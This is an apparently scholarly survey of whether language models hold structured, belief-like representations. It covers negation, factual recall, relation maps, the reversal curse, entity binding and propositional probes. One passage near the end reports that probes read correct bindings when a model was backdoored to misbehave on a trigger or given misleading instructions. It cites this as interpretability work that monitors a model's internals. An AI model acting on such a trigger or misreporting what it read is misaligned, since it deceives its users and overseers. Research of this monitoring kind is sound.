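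Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if ascribing them makes the best sense of it. Chalmers contrasts two versions from the 1970s. Donald Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, while David Lewis's may use all the physical facts. Millière and Buckner report that Cappelen and Dever (2025) apply a strong form of the view to language models. Cappelen and Dever hold that we are justified in crediting the models with the beliefs and intentions that answering questions presupposes, because we reliably and literally describe them as answering questions. Dispositionalists reach a similar position by identifying a belief with a pattern of dispositions. For the belief that Paris is in France, the pattern might include dispositions to say so, to look for Paris on a map of France, and to be surprised at finding it elsewhere.

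The standard counterexample is a machine, described by Ned Block in 1981, that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table of possible exchanges. It behaves as if it understands, yet most people who hear how it works conclude that it understands nothing. Language models aren't like this machine, since, as Millière and Buckner point out, they produce text that isn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But Block's example suggests that a system's inner workings can matter even when its behaviour is perfect.

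Interpretationists and their opponents both require sensitivity to negation. An interpretationist who credits a model with the belief that Paris is in France expects it to deny that Paris is not in France, to keep denying it when the wording changes, and to draw consequences accordingly. If the model does none of this, the interpretation fails. For present purposes, the two camps disagree only about whether evidence about a model's internals could overturn a belief attribution that its behaviour supports. On either view, inner structure is valuable evidence for predicting what a model will do in untested cases. What else is required for a represented truth value to amount to belief is a separate question.

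### Degrees of sensitivity to negation

Researchers who report that a model is, or is not, sensitive to negation may mean at least five different things. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. The output shifts when someone adds "not".
2. The answer to the negated question is right.
3. The activations encode polarity.
4. The truth value that the model represents reverses between a statement and its negation.
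5. The model treats *p* and not-*p* as incompatible when it draws inferences.

A change in a model's output when "not" is added is almost no evidence that the model represents negation. Even a model that only adds up associations will give somewhat different probabilities after "Paris is not in" than after "Paris is in", because the input has an extra word. It may still rank "France" first both times.

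Right answers are better evidence, but they can come from shortcuts. If every negated statement in a test happens to be true, a model can get them all right by answering "true" whenever "not" appears. A model that treats "not a gas" as "a solid" will also be right much of the time.

Evidence that the activations encode polarity is about the model's internals rather than its behaviour, and is subject to the usual reservations about probes. A probe for polarity may have learned to detect the word "not", which doesn't always negate the content that follows it. For example, "Not only Lyon is in France" implies that Lyon is in France. The five degrees are ordered by how much of the logical role of negation each one involves, but a degree doesn't necessarily include all those below it, since a model may encode polarity without using it.

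Reversal of a represented truth value is a considerably stronger condition, because the model has to combine polarity with content. Write *s* = +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negative one, and *c* = +1 if the affirmed or negated content is true and −1 if it is false. The truth value of the whole statement is then

*t* = *s* × *c*

"Paris is not in Spain" has *s* = −1 and *c* = −1, so *t* = *s* × *c* = +1, which correctly marks it as true. A weighted sum of *s* and *c* can't replace the product. Suppose that the score *a* × *s* + *b* × *c* + *k* were positive for every true statement and negative for every false one. The two kinds of true statement would score *a* + *b* + *k* and −*a* − *b* + *k*, which add up to 2*k*, so *k* would have to be positive. The two kinds of false statement would score *a* − *b* + *k* and −*a* + *b* + *k*, which also add up to 2*k*, so *k* would have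 to be negative, which is a contradiction. A model's activations could therefore encode both polarity and the facts perfectly without representing whether the negated statement is true. To represent that, a later step has to combine the two nonlinearly.

The formula holds for logical negation of a whole statement, but negation in ordinary language doesn't always work that way. Boleda compares "not" to a binary switch in "I will not come to lunch", but adds that in many contexts it is far from one, since "not unhappy" does not mean "happy". "Unhappy" is a contrary of "happy", so a person can be neither. A model that flipped the truth value at every negative word or prefix would get this wrong, so a fair test has to distinguish negation of a statement from a negative element within a word.

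Only the fifth degree meets the first premise in full. A model could pass a test of reversal on single statements by marking "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is not in France" as false, without either verdict affecting anything else it concludes. Treating the two statements as incompatible means that accepting one counts against accepting the other, and that the model can use a negation to draw conclusions. If it is told that Greg lives in Italy or Spain and that he does not live in Italy, it should conclude that he lives in Spain. The content has to be new, because otherwise the model may have learned the conclusion as an association.

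The strictest version of this ability is making what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018) call *bare inferential transitions*, which are steps from one language-like representation to another that follow a truth-preserving rule regardless of subject matter. Language models may come close to this ability and still not use it. Millière and Buckner, who discuss these transitions in connection with language models, cite evidence that models can form a general circuit for syllogisms that does not depend on content, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when the conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. A test would need to include unbelievable conclusions to detect the override, but if it used only those, it might miss the rule.

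## How stored facts link a subject to a predicate

The knowledge that can override a general rule of inference is stored in a model's weights. Nobody can read a fact off the weights, so researchers study *factual recall*. They give a model a subject and a relation, as in "The Colosseum is in the country of", and trace how it produces the missing word. If stored facts have subject-predicate structure, researchers should find one part of the computation that handles the Colosseum and is reused in other questions about it, and another part that handles the relation and is reused for other buildings.

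### From "Colosseum" to "Italy"

The account that most later work builds on comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 prompts each, all of which the model completed correctly. Recall has three steps on their account:

1. *Enrichment.* Feed-forward blocks in the early layers add information about the subject to the activation at its last token.
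2. *Arrival of the relation.* Attention carries information from "is in the country of" to the last position in the prompt.
3. *Extraction.* In the upper layers, attention at the last position picks the requested attribute out of the subject's activation.

To measure enrichment, they applied the logit lens to the subject's activation and calculated what share of the 50 top-ranked tokens appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to almost half. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Switching off the early feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88 percent, compared with less than 30 percent for attention.

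To find the order in which the model uses the relation and the subject, they stopped the last position from attending to chosen words across a few adjacent layers. Blocking attention to the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 percent, while blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60 percent and had its effect in later layers. In GPT-2, attention wrote the final answer to the last position as its top-ranked token for 68.2 percent of prompts. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's activation, so attention must be selecting it from many other attributes.

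Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a subject at the start of a prompt gets the same activation whether the rest of the prompt is about its country or its age. The same vector is therefore used with many predicates, as subject-predicate structure requires.

Later work has complicated this account without overturning it. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward blocks in GPT-type models, but finds that Qwen-based models rely more on attention. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looks for the smallest set of layers that a subject's activation must pass through before the model can recall a given attribute. These sets often skip layers, and several different sets can suffice, so a fact has no single location. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall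 in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding more directly about structure: researchers can isolate the relation's information from the subject's at the last token and transplant it into another prompt.

### Relations as linear maps

If the subject's activation already contains the answer, extracting it might be a simple operation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for some relations it is close to

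LRE(*s*) = *β* *W*ᵣ *s* + *b*ᵣ

Here *s* is the subject's activation in an intermediate layer. The matrix *W*ᵣ (a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another) and the vector *b*ᵣ belong to the relation *r*. The constant *β* corrects a tendency to underestimate how much the output changes. The result approximates the final activation, which the model decodes into its answer. LRE stands for linear relational embedding, although adding *b*ᵣ makes the map affine. Hernandez and colleagues estimated the matrix without training, by measuring how small changes to *s* alter the model's output for eight example subjects and averaging the results. They then applied the map to other subjects.

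These maps resemble predicates in that the same map applies to every subject. The map for "plays the instrument" should take Miles Davis to the trumpet and Carol Jantsch to the tuba, and a different map applied to the same Davis vector should return a different fact about him. Strictly, though, such a map corresponds to a function like *the country of x*, which takes Paris to France, whereas the predicate "is in France" takes Paris to *true*. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get a predicate from such a function, which it credits to Chanin and colleagues. Running the city-to-country map backwards from "France" gives a vector that works as a probe for French cities. This probe is a fair counterpart of "is in France", although it doesn't show that the model itself ever computes whether a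 city is in France.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J and other models. For 48 percent of the relations, the map reproduced the first token of the model's own answer for most subjects. Linear methods failed almost entirely on some other relations. For company CEOs, none matched more than 6 percent of GPT-J's answers, although the model named 69 CEOs correctly. So these models extract facts in more than one way.

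They also inverted the maps to edit activations. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they computed the change to his vector that would turn "trumpet" into "guitar". These edits generally worked better for relations with more accurate maps (the correlation was 0.84), which is evidence that the model uses the information the maps extract. But they took the target, "guitar", from another musician, Cat Stevens, and tested only whether the instrument changed, so an edit that turned Davis's vector entirely into Stevens's would also have passed.

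Two later results make the maps look less like predicates. Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the gender associated with occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics were almost interchangeable, with around 65 percent accuracy in any pairing. Maps that return countries also worked on one another's subjects. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as "country of X". If so, a map might return a country associated with a person without distinguishing her country of birth from her country of death.

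Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, asked why some relations are much more linear than others. In the model OLMo-3-7B, the linear map for a country's capital matched the model's answer 87.5 percent of the time, while the map for a person's father matched it 7.5 percent of the time. They then built a readout for each type of subject using only the prompt "{} is known for", which names no relation. Across 28 relations, the higher this readout ranked the model's answer, the better the relation's own map tended to work, with a correlation of 0.74. A relation seems to be linear mostly when its answer is already prominent in the subject's activation.

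Some relations with few possible answers are exceptions. For example, the map for the gender of a name does well, although nobody is chiefly known for that. Some successes also don't depend on information about the person. When asked where people studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map could match those cases by always producing that word.

### Recall by addition

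A model could complete the Colosseum prompt without applying anything to anything. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, argue that models mostly recall facts by adding up independent contributions. With invented numbers, it works like this:

| Contribution to the score of | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Colosseum" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "country of" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

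The model outputs "Italy" because it is the only word that both parts of the prompt make more likely, though no step looks up which country the Colosseum is in.

Chughtai and colleagues mainly examined Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. Attention in each layer consists of several *heads*, which move information separately. The researchers calculated how much each head added to the answer's logit from the subject's tokens and from the relation's. In "subject heads", the subject's contribution was at least ten times the relation's, and in "relation heads" the reverse was true. "Mixed heads" drew on both, and feed-forward blocks at the last position promoted many answers of the right kind. Subject heads could promote the wrong answer, as when one promoted "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Patching the main relation heads did not lower performance on average, which suggests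 that their output hardly depends on the subject. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division in the newer Gemma 3, where some heads retrieve the specific answer and others its category, such as cities.

Addition and predication differ in whether the effect of the relation depends on the subject, and some sets of facts require that it does. Transplanting the relation from one prompt to another can't distinguish the two, because a relation that simply adds its own contribution will work in the new prompt too.

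Suppose that Anna was born in Italy and died in Spain, while Ben was born in Spain and died in Italy. Let *x* be the lead that the name "Anna" gives Italy over Spain, and *y* the lead that "Ben" gives it. Let *p* and *q* be the leads that "was born in" and "died in" give Italy. To answer all four questions by addition, a model needs

*x* + *p* > 0 (Anna was born in Italy)
*x* + *q* < 0 (Anna died in Spain)
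*y* + *p* < 0 (Ben was born in Spain)
*y* + *q* > 0 (Ben died in Italy)

Adding the first and last lines gives *x* + *y* + *p* + *q* > 0. Adding the middle two gives *x* + *y* + *p* + *q* < 0. No numbers satisfy both, however large the model is. A sum fails for negation in much the same way. In a model that reliably answers crossed questions like these, the relation must affect *which* of the subject's attributes the model uses.

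The examples in *Summing Up the Facts* include a player's sport, a landmark's country and a country's capital. These answers are different kinds of thing, so adding the separate contributions from the subject and the relation is usually enough to identify the right one. But addition may not be the whole mechanism. Subject heads sometimes change what they attend to depending on the relation, mixed heads read from relation words that already contain information about the subject, and preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

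The same test applies to the linear maps. A purely additive model would use one matrix *W* for all relations and change only the vector *b*ᵣ. Hernandez and colleagues tried the simplest version, which has no matrix and adds a fixed vector for each relation to *s*, and it did much worse than the full map. A shared matrix would be a fairer comparison, and Rohweder and colleagues' readout is close to one. It put the right country among its top five tokens for 71 percent of the cities they tested, before any relation had boosted countries. For a fact as prominent as a city's country, a sum may well be enough. Tests of predication should therefore use crossed facts, preferably obscure ones.

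### The reversal curse

Every mechanism described so far runs from the subject to the attribute. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that models trained on "A is B" did not learn the reverse, "B is A".

"B is A" is shorthand for the inverse of "A is B". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names does not always give a valid inverse. For instance, the valid inverse of "Paris is in France" is "France contains Paris". A fair test has to use a reversal that the original fact supports.

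Berglund and colleagues used invented celebrities, so the facts could not have been in the models' earlier training. Thirty facts put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'") and 30 put the description first, each with 30 paraphrases that kept the order. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these sentences and then asked reworded questions in both directions. When training had put the description first, the largest version gave the right name for 96.7 percent of descriptions, but the right description for only 0.1 percent of names. When training had put the name first, it gave the right description for 50.0 percent of names, but never the right name for a description. Given a description after name-first training, the models assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more paraphrases and extra training facts in both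 orders made no difference.

They found a milder version with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79 percent of the celebrities tested. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity child only 33 percent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented names because nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4's training text contained.

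Chughtai and colleagues' explanation is that training on "A is B" strengthens a route on which the model enriches A and then extracts B. That training doesn't require the model to produce A from B, and a name usually has different input and output vectors.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved a version of this for a simplified one-layer transformer. If the transformer learns only facts like "Alice's husband is Bob", its weights for going from husbands back to wives give every wife the same score. Sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" contain no information about who married whom, but when they are added to the training data, the most economical set of weights that fits all the sentences also favours Alice as Bob's wife. The proof assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact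 opposites. In practice, adding such sentences raised the success rate of a model with a billion weights from near zero to 50 percent.

Earlier remedies mostly trained the model in the missing direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Other methods hide words at any point in a sentence and train the model to restore them. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared two such methods, one using a model that reads in both directions and one using an ordinary left-to-right model. In the table, the "source" is the name the reversed question asks for.

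| Test | Two-way model | Left-to-right model with masking | Either, if training never hides the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple synthetic facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that both methods work only if training includes predicting the source. In the successful models, Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the activation for a fact stayed far from the activation for its reverse. Given a step from one fact to another, a linear probe couldn't reliably identify whether the second was the reverse of the first or one of certain other facts, such as an unrelated one in the left-to-right model. They conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries, though they can't exclude a nonlinear link between them.

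### Missing structure or one-way retrieval?

The reversal curse doesn't prove that models have no structured facts. Berglund and colleagues report that a model like GPT-4 can infer "B is A" when "A is B" appears in the prompt. The systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn describe concerns which thoughts a system can have, and it doesn't guarantee that the system can retrieve every stored fact from every starting point. People, too, recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, although Berglund and colleagues know of no human failure as complete as the one they found in models.

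The reversal curse also counts against the simplest alternative to structure, a plain association between two names like the one a bag of words provides. Such an association would work equally well in both directions, but what the models store does not.

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained standard transformers on artificial facts in which every person and relation had its own vector instead of a name made of tokens. These models learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction, so the architecture can learn inversion as a general rule. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98.

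Wang and Sun attribute the failure with ordinary names to the transformer representing the same person differently in different roles. It builds its representation of a subject from the name in the lower layers, but forms its representation of a predicted object in the upper layers, and ordinary training does little to connect the two. They also suspect that learning about one person interferes with learning about others with similar names. A redesigned model that predicts representations of people instead of words could reverse facts, but it did worse when more people shared part of a name.

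Retrieval works in only one direction, probably because the weights store directed entries rather than a single fact that the model can retrieve from either the subject or the object. This clearly fails the criterion of role-filler independence, since the stored representations of John as the one who loves Mary and as the one Mary loves seem to have little in common.

The evidence for reuse is much better when an entity stays in the role of subject. A model can answer many questions about a subject from one enriched activation, and for about half the relations that Hernandez and colleagues tested, one map works for most subjects. But some of these maps can easily replace each other, so it is doubtful that they are specific enough to count as predicates.

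Recall is also a poor test of new combinations, because the right answer is nearly always a pairing that the model saw in training. Even the invented celebrities don't help much, since Berglund and colleagues asked the model only for facts they had taught it. To apply Gareth Evans's test, researchers would teach the model one fact about a new name and then check whether it could use the name with other predicates. The editing experiment could also come closer to testing new combinations if researchers changed the instrument the model associates with Miles Davis and then checked that his birthplace had stayed the same. An easier way to present an unfamiliar pairing is to write it in the prompt, because the model has no stored answer to use.

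## How a model tracks which property belongs to which subject

Suppose a prompt reads "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome." The model's weights contain no information about this Alice, so it can reliably output where she lives only if its activations link her to Paris and keep that link separate from the one between Bob and Rome. This is the binding problem, and it arises whenever a text describes two or more things of the same kind.

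### Shared tags

Most later work starts from an account by Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. They propose that the model marks a subject and its attribute with the same abstract tag, which they call a *binding ID*:

1. Each pair gets a tag that doesn't depend on who or what is in the pair.
2. The activation at "Alice" encodes both Alice and tag 1, and the activation at "Bob" encodes both Bob and tag 2.
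3. The activation at "Paris" likewise encodes Paris and tag 1, and the one at "Rome" encodes Rome and tag 2.
4. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the attribute that has Bob's tag.

The tags are vectors, and the model attaches them by addition:

Alice: *f*(Alice) + *s*₁  Paris: *g*(Paris) + *a*₁
Bob: *f*(Bob) + *s*₂  Rome: *g*(Rome) + *a*₂

Here *f*(Alice) is the information about Alice herself, *s*₁ is the tag for the subject of pair 1, and *a*₁ is the matching tag for its attribute.

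Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on LLaMA 30b, with prompts that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand but left the model to supply the cities. When they replaced the activation at "France" with the activation at a different country from another prompt, the model gave the new country's capital for Alice and the original answer for Bob. So changing what the model represents about one subject can leave the rest unchanged, as subject-predicate structure requires.

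They then swapped only the tags. They estimated the difference between the two pairs' tags by averaging over 500 samples, and added or subtracted it at the names, the countries, or both. The table gives the model's accuracy, measured against the pairings in the original prompt.

| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
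| On the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| On the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| On both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The score compares only two possible answers, so a model guessing at random would score about 0.5. A score near 0 means the model consistently gave the other person's city. Swapping both sets of tags makes them match again and restores the correct answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

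The tags also work across tasks. With three people in the prompt, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, the researchers erased the tags and inserted ones they had estimated from the same task or a different one. Tags from the same task brought accuracy back to 0.88, tags from a task about coloured shapes to 0.71, and tags from a task about short biographies to only 0.47. The interventions worked better in larger models. One question-answering task was an exception, because the model used another mechanism for it.

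A tag that works for both homes and colours carries less information than a predicate. It links Alice to Paris but doesn't specify how they are related. If a prompt said that Alice was born in Paris and died in Rome, both cities would presumably share her tag, and the model would need something else to distinguish her birthplace from her place of death.

### First, second, third

The tag seems to mostly encode a place in a list. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave Llama2-7B prompts that put seven objects in seven boxes, beginning with the coffee in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H. They collected the model's activations at the box name in the question and looked for the directions along which these activations varied most. In the middle layers, one direction followed the order in which the boxes appeared.

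Moving the activation for Box Z one step along this direction made the model answer "stone" instead of "coffee", and two steps made it answer "map". A third step gave "map" again, and a fourth skipped "coat" and gave "string". Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step can fall short of the next range or jump over it.

Order in this sense differs from position in the text. If the prompt opens with "I will find out that", every box moves to a later token, but Box Z is still the first box. This distinction helps reconcile the result with an earlier one. Feng and Steinhardt changed the positions that the model assigns to the names and found almost no effect on its answers. But they did so after the model had computed the names' activations, which could already have contained the order.

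Dai and colleagues acknowledge that order and binding are interchangeable in prompts like theirs, where the first box always goes with the first object. A tag that marked each item's position would predict the same answers as a tag that marked which box and object belong together.

Counting works less well in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with between 2 and 72 billion weights, using lists of up to 20 pairs or triples. They argue that models combine three ways of finding an answer, and they designed prompts to separate them. In their main example, each prompt lists what four people love and then asks about one of them:

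| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Second prompt | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the model's run on the first prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer depends on what the copied activation contains.

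| What the activation contains | Answer after patching |
|---|---|
| The place of the pair in the list (second) | jam |
| The word in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing that the model uses | tea |

Position almost entirely determined the model's answer for items at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle of a list of 20, position accounted for only about 20 percent of answers, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring positions. The model relied more on the other two mechanisms there.

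The model needs the pointer for questions such as "Who loves tea?". Since "tea" comes after "Tim", the activation at "Tim" holds nothing about tea that the model could search for. To check that the activation held a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied in an activation for an answer, "cod", that didn't occur in the first prompt. The model didn't output "cod", but it did when they copied the activation from one layer later, after retrieval.

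A formula that combined all three mechanisms predicted the probabilities of a small Gemma model's answers with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only the place in the list scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for treating every answer as equally likely. The 0.44 understates how useful place is, because the formula put all the probability on a single item. Spreading the probability over neighbouring items raised the score to between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word the question asked for.

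A model has several partly redundant records of which property belongs to which subject. The one that works most like looking up what the text says about Ann is only part of what the model uses.

### Training that produces binding

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out when symbolic mechanisms appear. In one task, the network reads a sequence like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to continue with "tall". The actual sequences paired arbitrary tokens in new ways, so the network couldn't succeed by learning which tokens usually go together.

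To test for binding IDs, Li and Webb averaged the final-token activations over many questions about the first pair, and did the same for the second pair. They then subtracted one average and added the other, and counted a *flip* if the network switched to the other subject's attribute. They computed the averages from half of the subjects and tested them on the other half, so the added vectors could not encode the particular subjects in the test.

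A transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2 flipped every time. The rate fell to 44 percent when each token appeared only as a subject or only as an attribute during training. It was 23 percent with only five subjects and five attributes, which allow at most 800 different prompts, few enough to memorise. The low rate may also partly reflect poor averages, since half of five subjects is only two or three.

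Accuracy alone would not have shown these differences, as a related task illustrates. The network had to infer from an example whether to repeat the first or the second of two tokens. Some networks saw each token in only one role during training. They were almost always right on ordinary test items, but their flip rate was near zero, and those with a small vocabulary failed when the tokens exchanged roles. They had learned which tokens go with which role instead of the rule. Some networks with small vocabularies developed the more abstract mechanism, but only when training continued well after their accuracy levelled off.

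Attention isn't necessary, since a plain feed-forward network also flipped every time on the binding task, although Li and Webb don't know how it implements the mechanism. In these experiments, neither architecture guaranteed structure, but both learned it when the training was varied enough to make shortcuts fail. Large language models train on far more varied data, but their training is so different from these small tasks that the flip rates can't be applied to them.

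### Who did what to whom

Knowing that Alice and Paris go together is enough to interpret "Alice lives in Paris", because the reverse makes no sense. But "The lawyer saved the author" still makes sense with the nouns swapped, so a tag that the two nouns share isn't enough to determine who saved whom.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested four base models on sentences of this kind. The models were BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the largest of which has 8 billion weights. They compared each of 94 sentences with several variants. For "The lawyer saved the author", the two most important variants are "The author was saved by the lawyer", which describes the same event in different grammar, and "The author saved the lawyer", which describes the reverse event in the same grammar. They represented each sentence by one vector, usually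 the activation at the final full stop, and compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

In all four models, the original sentence was more similar to the sentence with the reverse meaning than to the passive sentence with the same meaning. About 120 people also rated the similarity of the sentences, and they rated the passive sentence as more similar to the original.

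A second experiment tested whether the information was present but had little weight. It used 12 constructions, such as "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", and a linear classifier to decide whether two sentences had the same giver and recipient. Most scores for the models' activations were below 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Scores for the best layer, which was in GPT-2, ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which constructions the researchers held out for testing.

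Attention was more informative. The classifier reached 0.79 using the attention weights of a single BERT head, and in most constructions the verb attended more to the giver than to the recipient. Denning and colleagues compare the 0.79 with a human figure of 0.703, which is the share of participants who rated sentences with matching roles as more similar, not how often people know who gave the milk to whom.

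Brain scans offer some similar evidence. Neuroscientists scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences, many of which rearranged the same words. They checked whether sentences that produced similar brain activity also had similar representations in several kinds of computer model. On the rearranged sentences, the correlation in the brain's language network was −0.20 for simple averages of word vectors and −0.05 for transformers. Two kinds of model that represented sentence structure explicitly did slightly better, with correlations of 0.05 for a graph of the sentence's meaning and 0.07 for a hybrid that grouped word vectors by their role in the event.

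These correlations are all small, partly because individual scans are noisy. The same researchers also asked 502 people to rate how similar in meaning the sentences were. On the rearranged sentences, the transformers' correlation with these ratings was 0.64 and the hybrid's was 0.70, a much less dramatic gap.

### What whole-sentence similarity measures

A representation can contain a sentence's structure perfectly and still fail a similarity test. Suppose a model represents each sentence with three numbers. The first stands for the words it contains, the second is 1 if the lawyer saves the author and −1 if the author saves the lawyer, and the third is 3 for active sentences and −3 for passive ones:

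"The lawyer saved the author" = (2, 1, 3)
"The author was saved by the lawyer" = (2, 1, −3)
"The author saved the lawyer" = (2, −1, 3)

The cosine similarity between the first sentence and its passive form is (4 + 1 − 9)/14 = −0.29. Between the first sentence and its reversal, it is (4 − 1 + 9)/14 = 0.86. Denning and colleagues found the same pattern. The reversal has the higher similarity because grammar has more weight than roles, but the second coordinate of each vector still shows who saved whom.

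The classifier in the second experiment was meant to avoid this problem, but it worked mainly on the difference between two sentences' activations, which creates another. If a number encodes the roles as 1 or −1, the difference is 0 when the roles match and 2 or −2 when they don't. A linear classifier that puts both 2 and −2 on one side of its threshold must put 0 there too, so it can succeed only if something else breaks the symmetry, such as always subtracting the sentences in an order that makes the mismatches positive. The success with BERT's attention head suggests that the set-up left some way around this limitation, but poor results from such a classifier are still weak evidence that the information is missing.

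It also matters which token's activation researchers examine. Denning and colleagues point out that in most models only the last token can reflect the whole sentence. But a model doesn't have to store the whole sentence in one vector, since later tokens can attend to earlier ones. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-70B, the final token's activation does not fully record which objects are in which boxes.

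Averaging the activations of all the tokens, which Denning and colleagues also tried, would erase bindings that depend on added tags. For Alice in Paris and Bob in Rome, the total is

*f*(Alice) + *s*₁ + *g*(Paris) + *a*₁ + *f*(Bob) + *s*₂ + *g*(Rome) + *a*₂

Swapping Paris and Rome doesn't change the sum of the four activations, so the sum doesn't show which city belongs to which subject. Tags therefore work only while the model keeps the activations separate. Tensor products would preserve the pairing even in a sum, because they multiply each subject's vector by its property's vector.

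Whole-sentence similarity is therefore a fair test of whether models give structure as much weight as people do, but a poor test of whether they represent structure at all. Denning and colleagues mainly draw the narrower conclusion that role information influences the models' representations more weakly. In the brain study, the hybrid model, which was the most successful rival to transformers, depended on GPT-4, itself a transformer, to sort the words into roles.

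### Reading statements off the activations

Researchers can assemble a statement from several tokens instead of looking for all of it in one vector. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) took an early step by reading the current properties and relations of things in a story from the activations of two older models, BART and T5. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) used binding to produce explicit statements, such as "lives in (Alice, Laos)". The paper used Tulu-2-13b, a post-trained version of Llama 2, and texts that each gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people.

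A *propositional probe* works in three steps:

1. Four simple probes examine the activation at every token, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. The country probe has a direction for each country, which is the average activation for that country minus the average over all countries. It returns the best match, or nothing if no match is strong enough.
2. A measure of *binding similarity* compares the activations of two tokens within the part of activation space that holds the tags. It should be high for "Alice" and "Laos" and low for "Bob" and "Laos".
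3. For each country, occupation and food that the probes find, the procedure picks the name with the highest binding similarity and outputs the pair.

Feng and colleagues built the probes from texts that followed a simple template. They tested the probes on short stories that another model had written from the same kind of facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. To score the output, they divided the number of statements that appear in both the output and the correct list by the number that appear in either. A probe that swapped the two people's countries but got everything else right would score 0.5, because four of the eight distinct statements would appear in both. The probes scored within 10 percent of the score from prompting.

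The probes were more accurate than the model's own answers in three situations where the model tends to misreport the text: when the prompt contained misleading instructions, when the model had been trained to misbehave in response to a trigger, and when gender stereotypes biased its answers. The activations can therefore contain the right bindings even when the model's answer is wrong. This is the most encouraging result so far for listing the propositions that a model represents.

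But these probes can express very little. They don't detect the predicate. The procedure assigns "lives in" because Laos is a country, so it would give the same output if the text said that Alice was born in Laos or had fled from it. It also can't represent that Alice loves Bob, because it pairs names only with countries, occupations and foods.

The procedure also cannot express negation. If a text says "Greg is not a nurse" and the occupation probe responds to "nurse", the procedure still assigns the occupation to the best-matching name. If that name is Greg, the output is "works as (Greg, nurse)", the same as for "Greg is a nurse". A log of the model's propositions built this way would record the two contradictory statements as the same fact.

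## What models do with the word "not"

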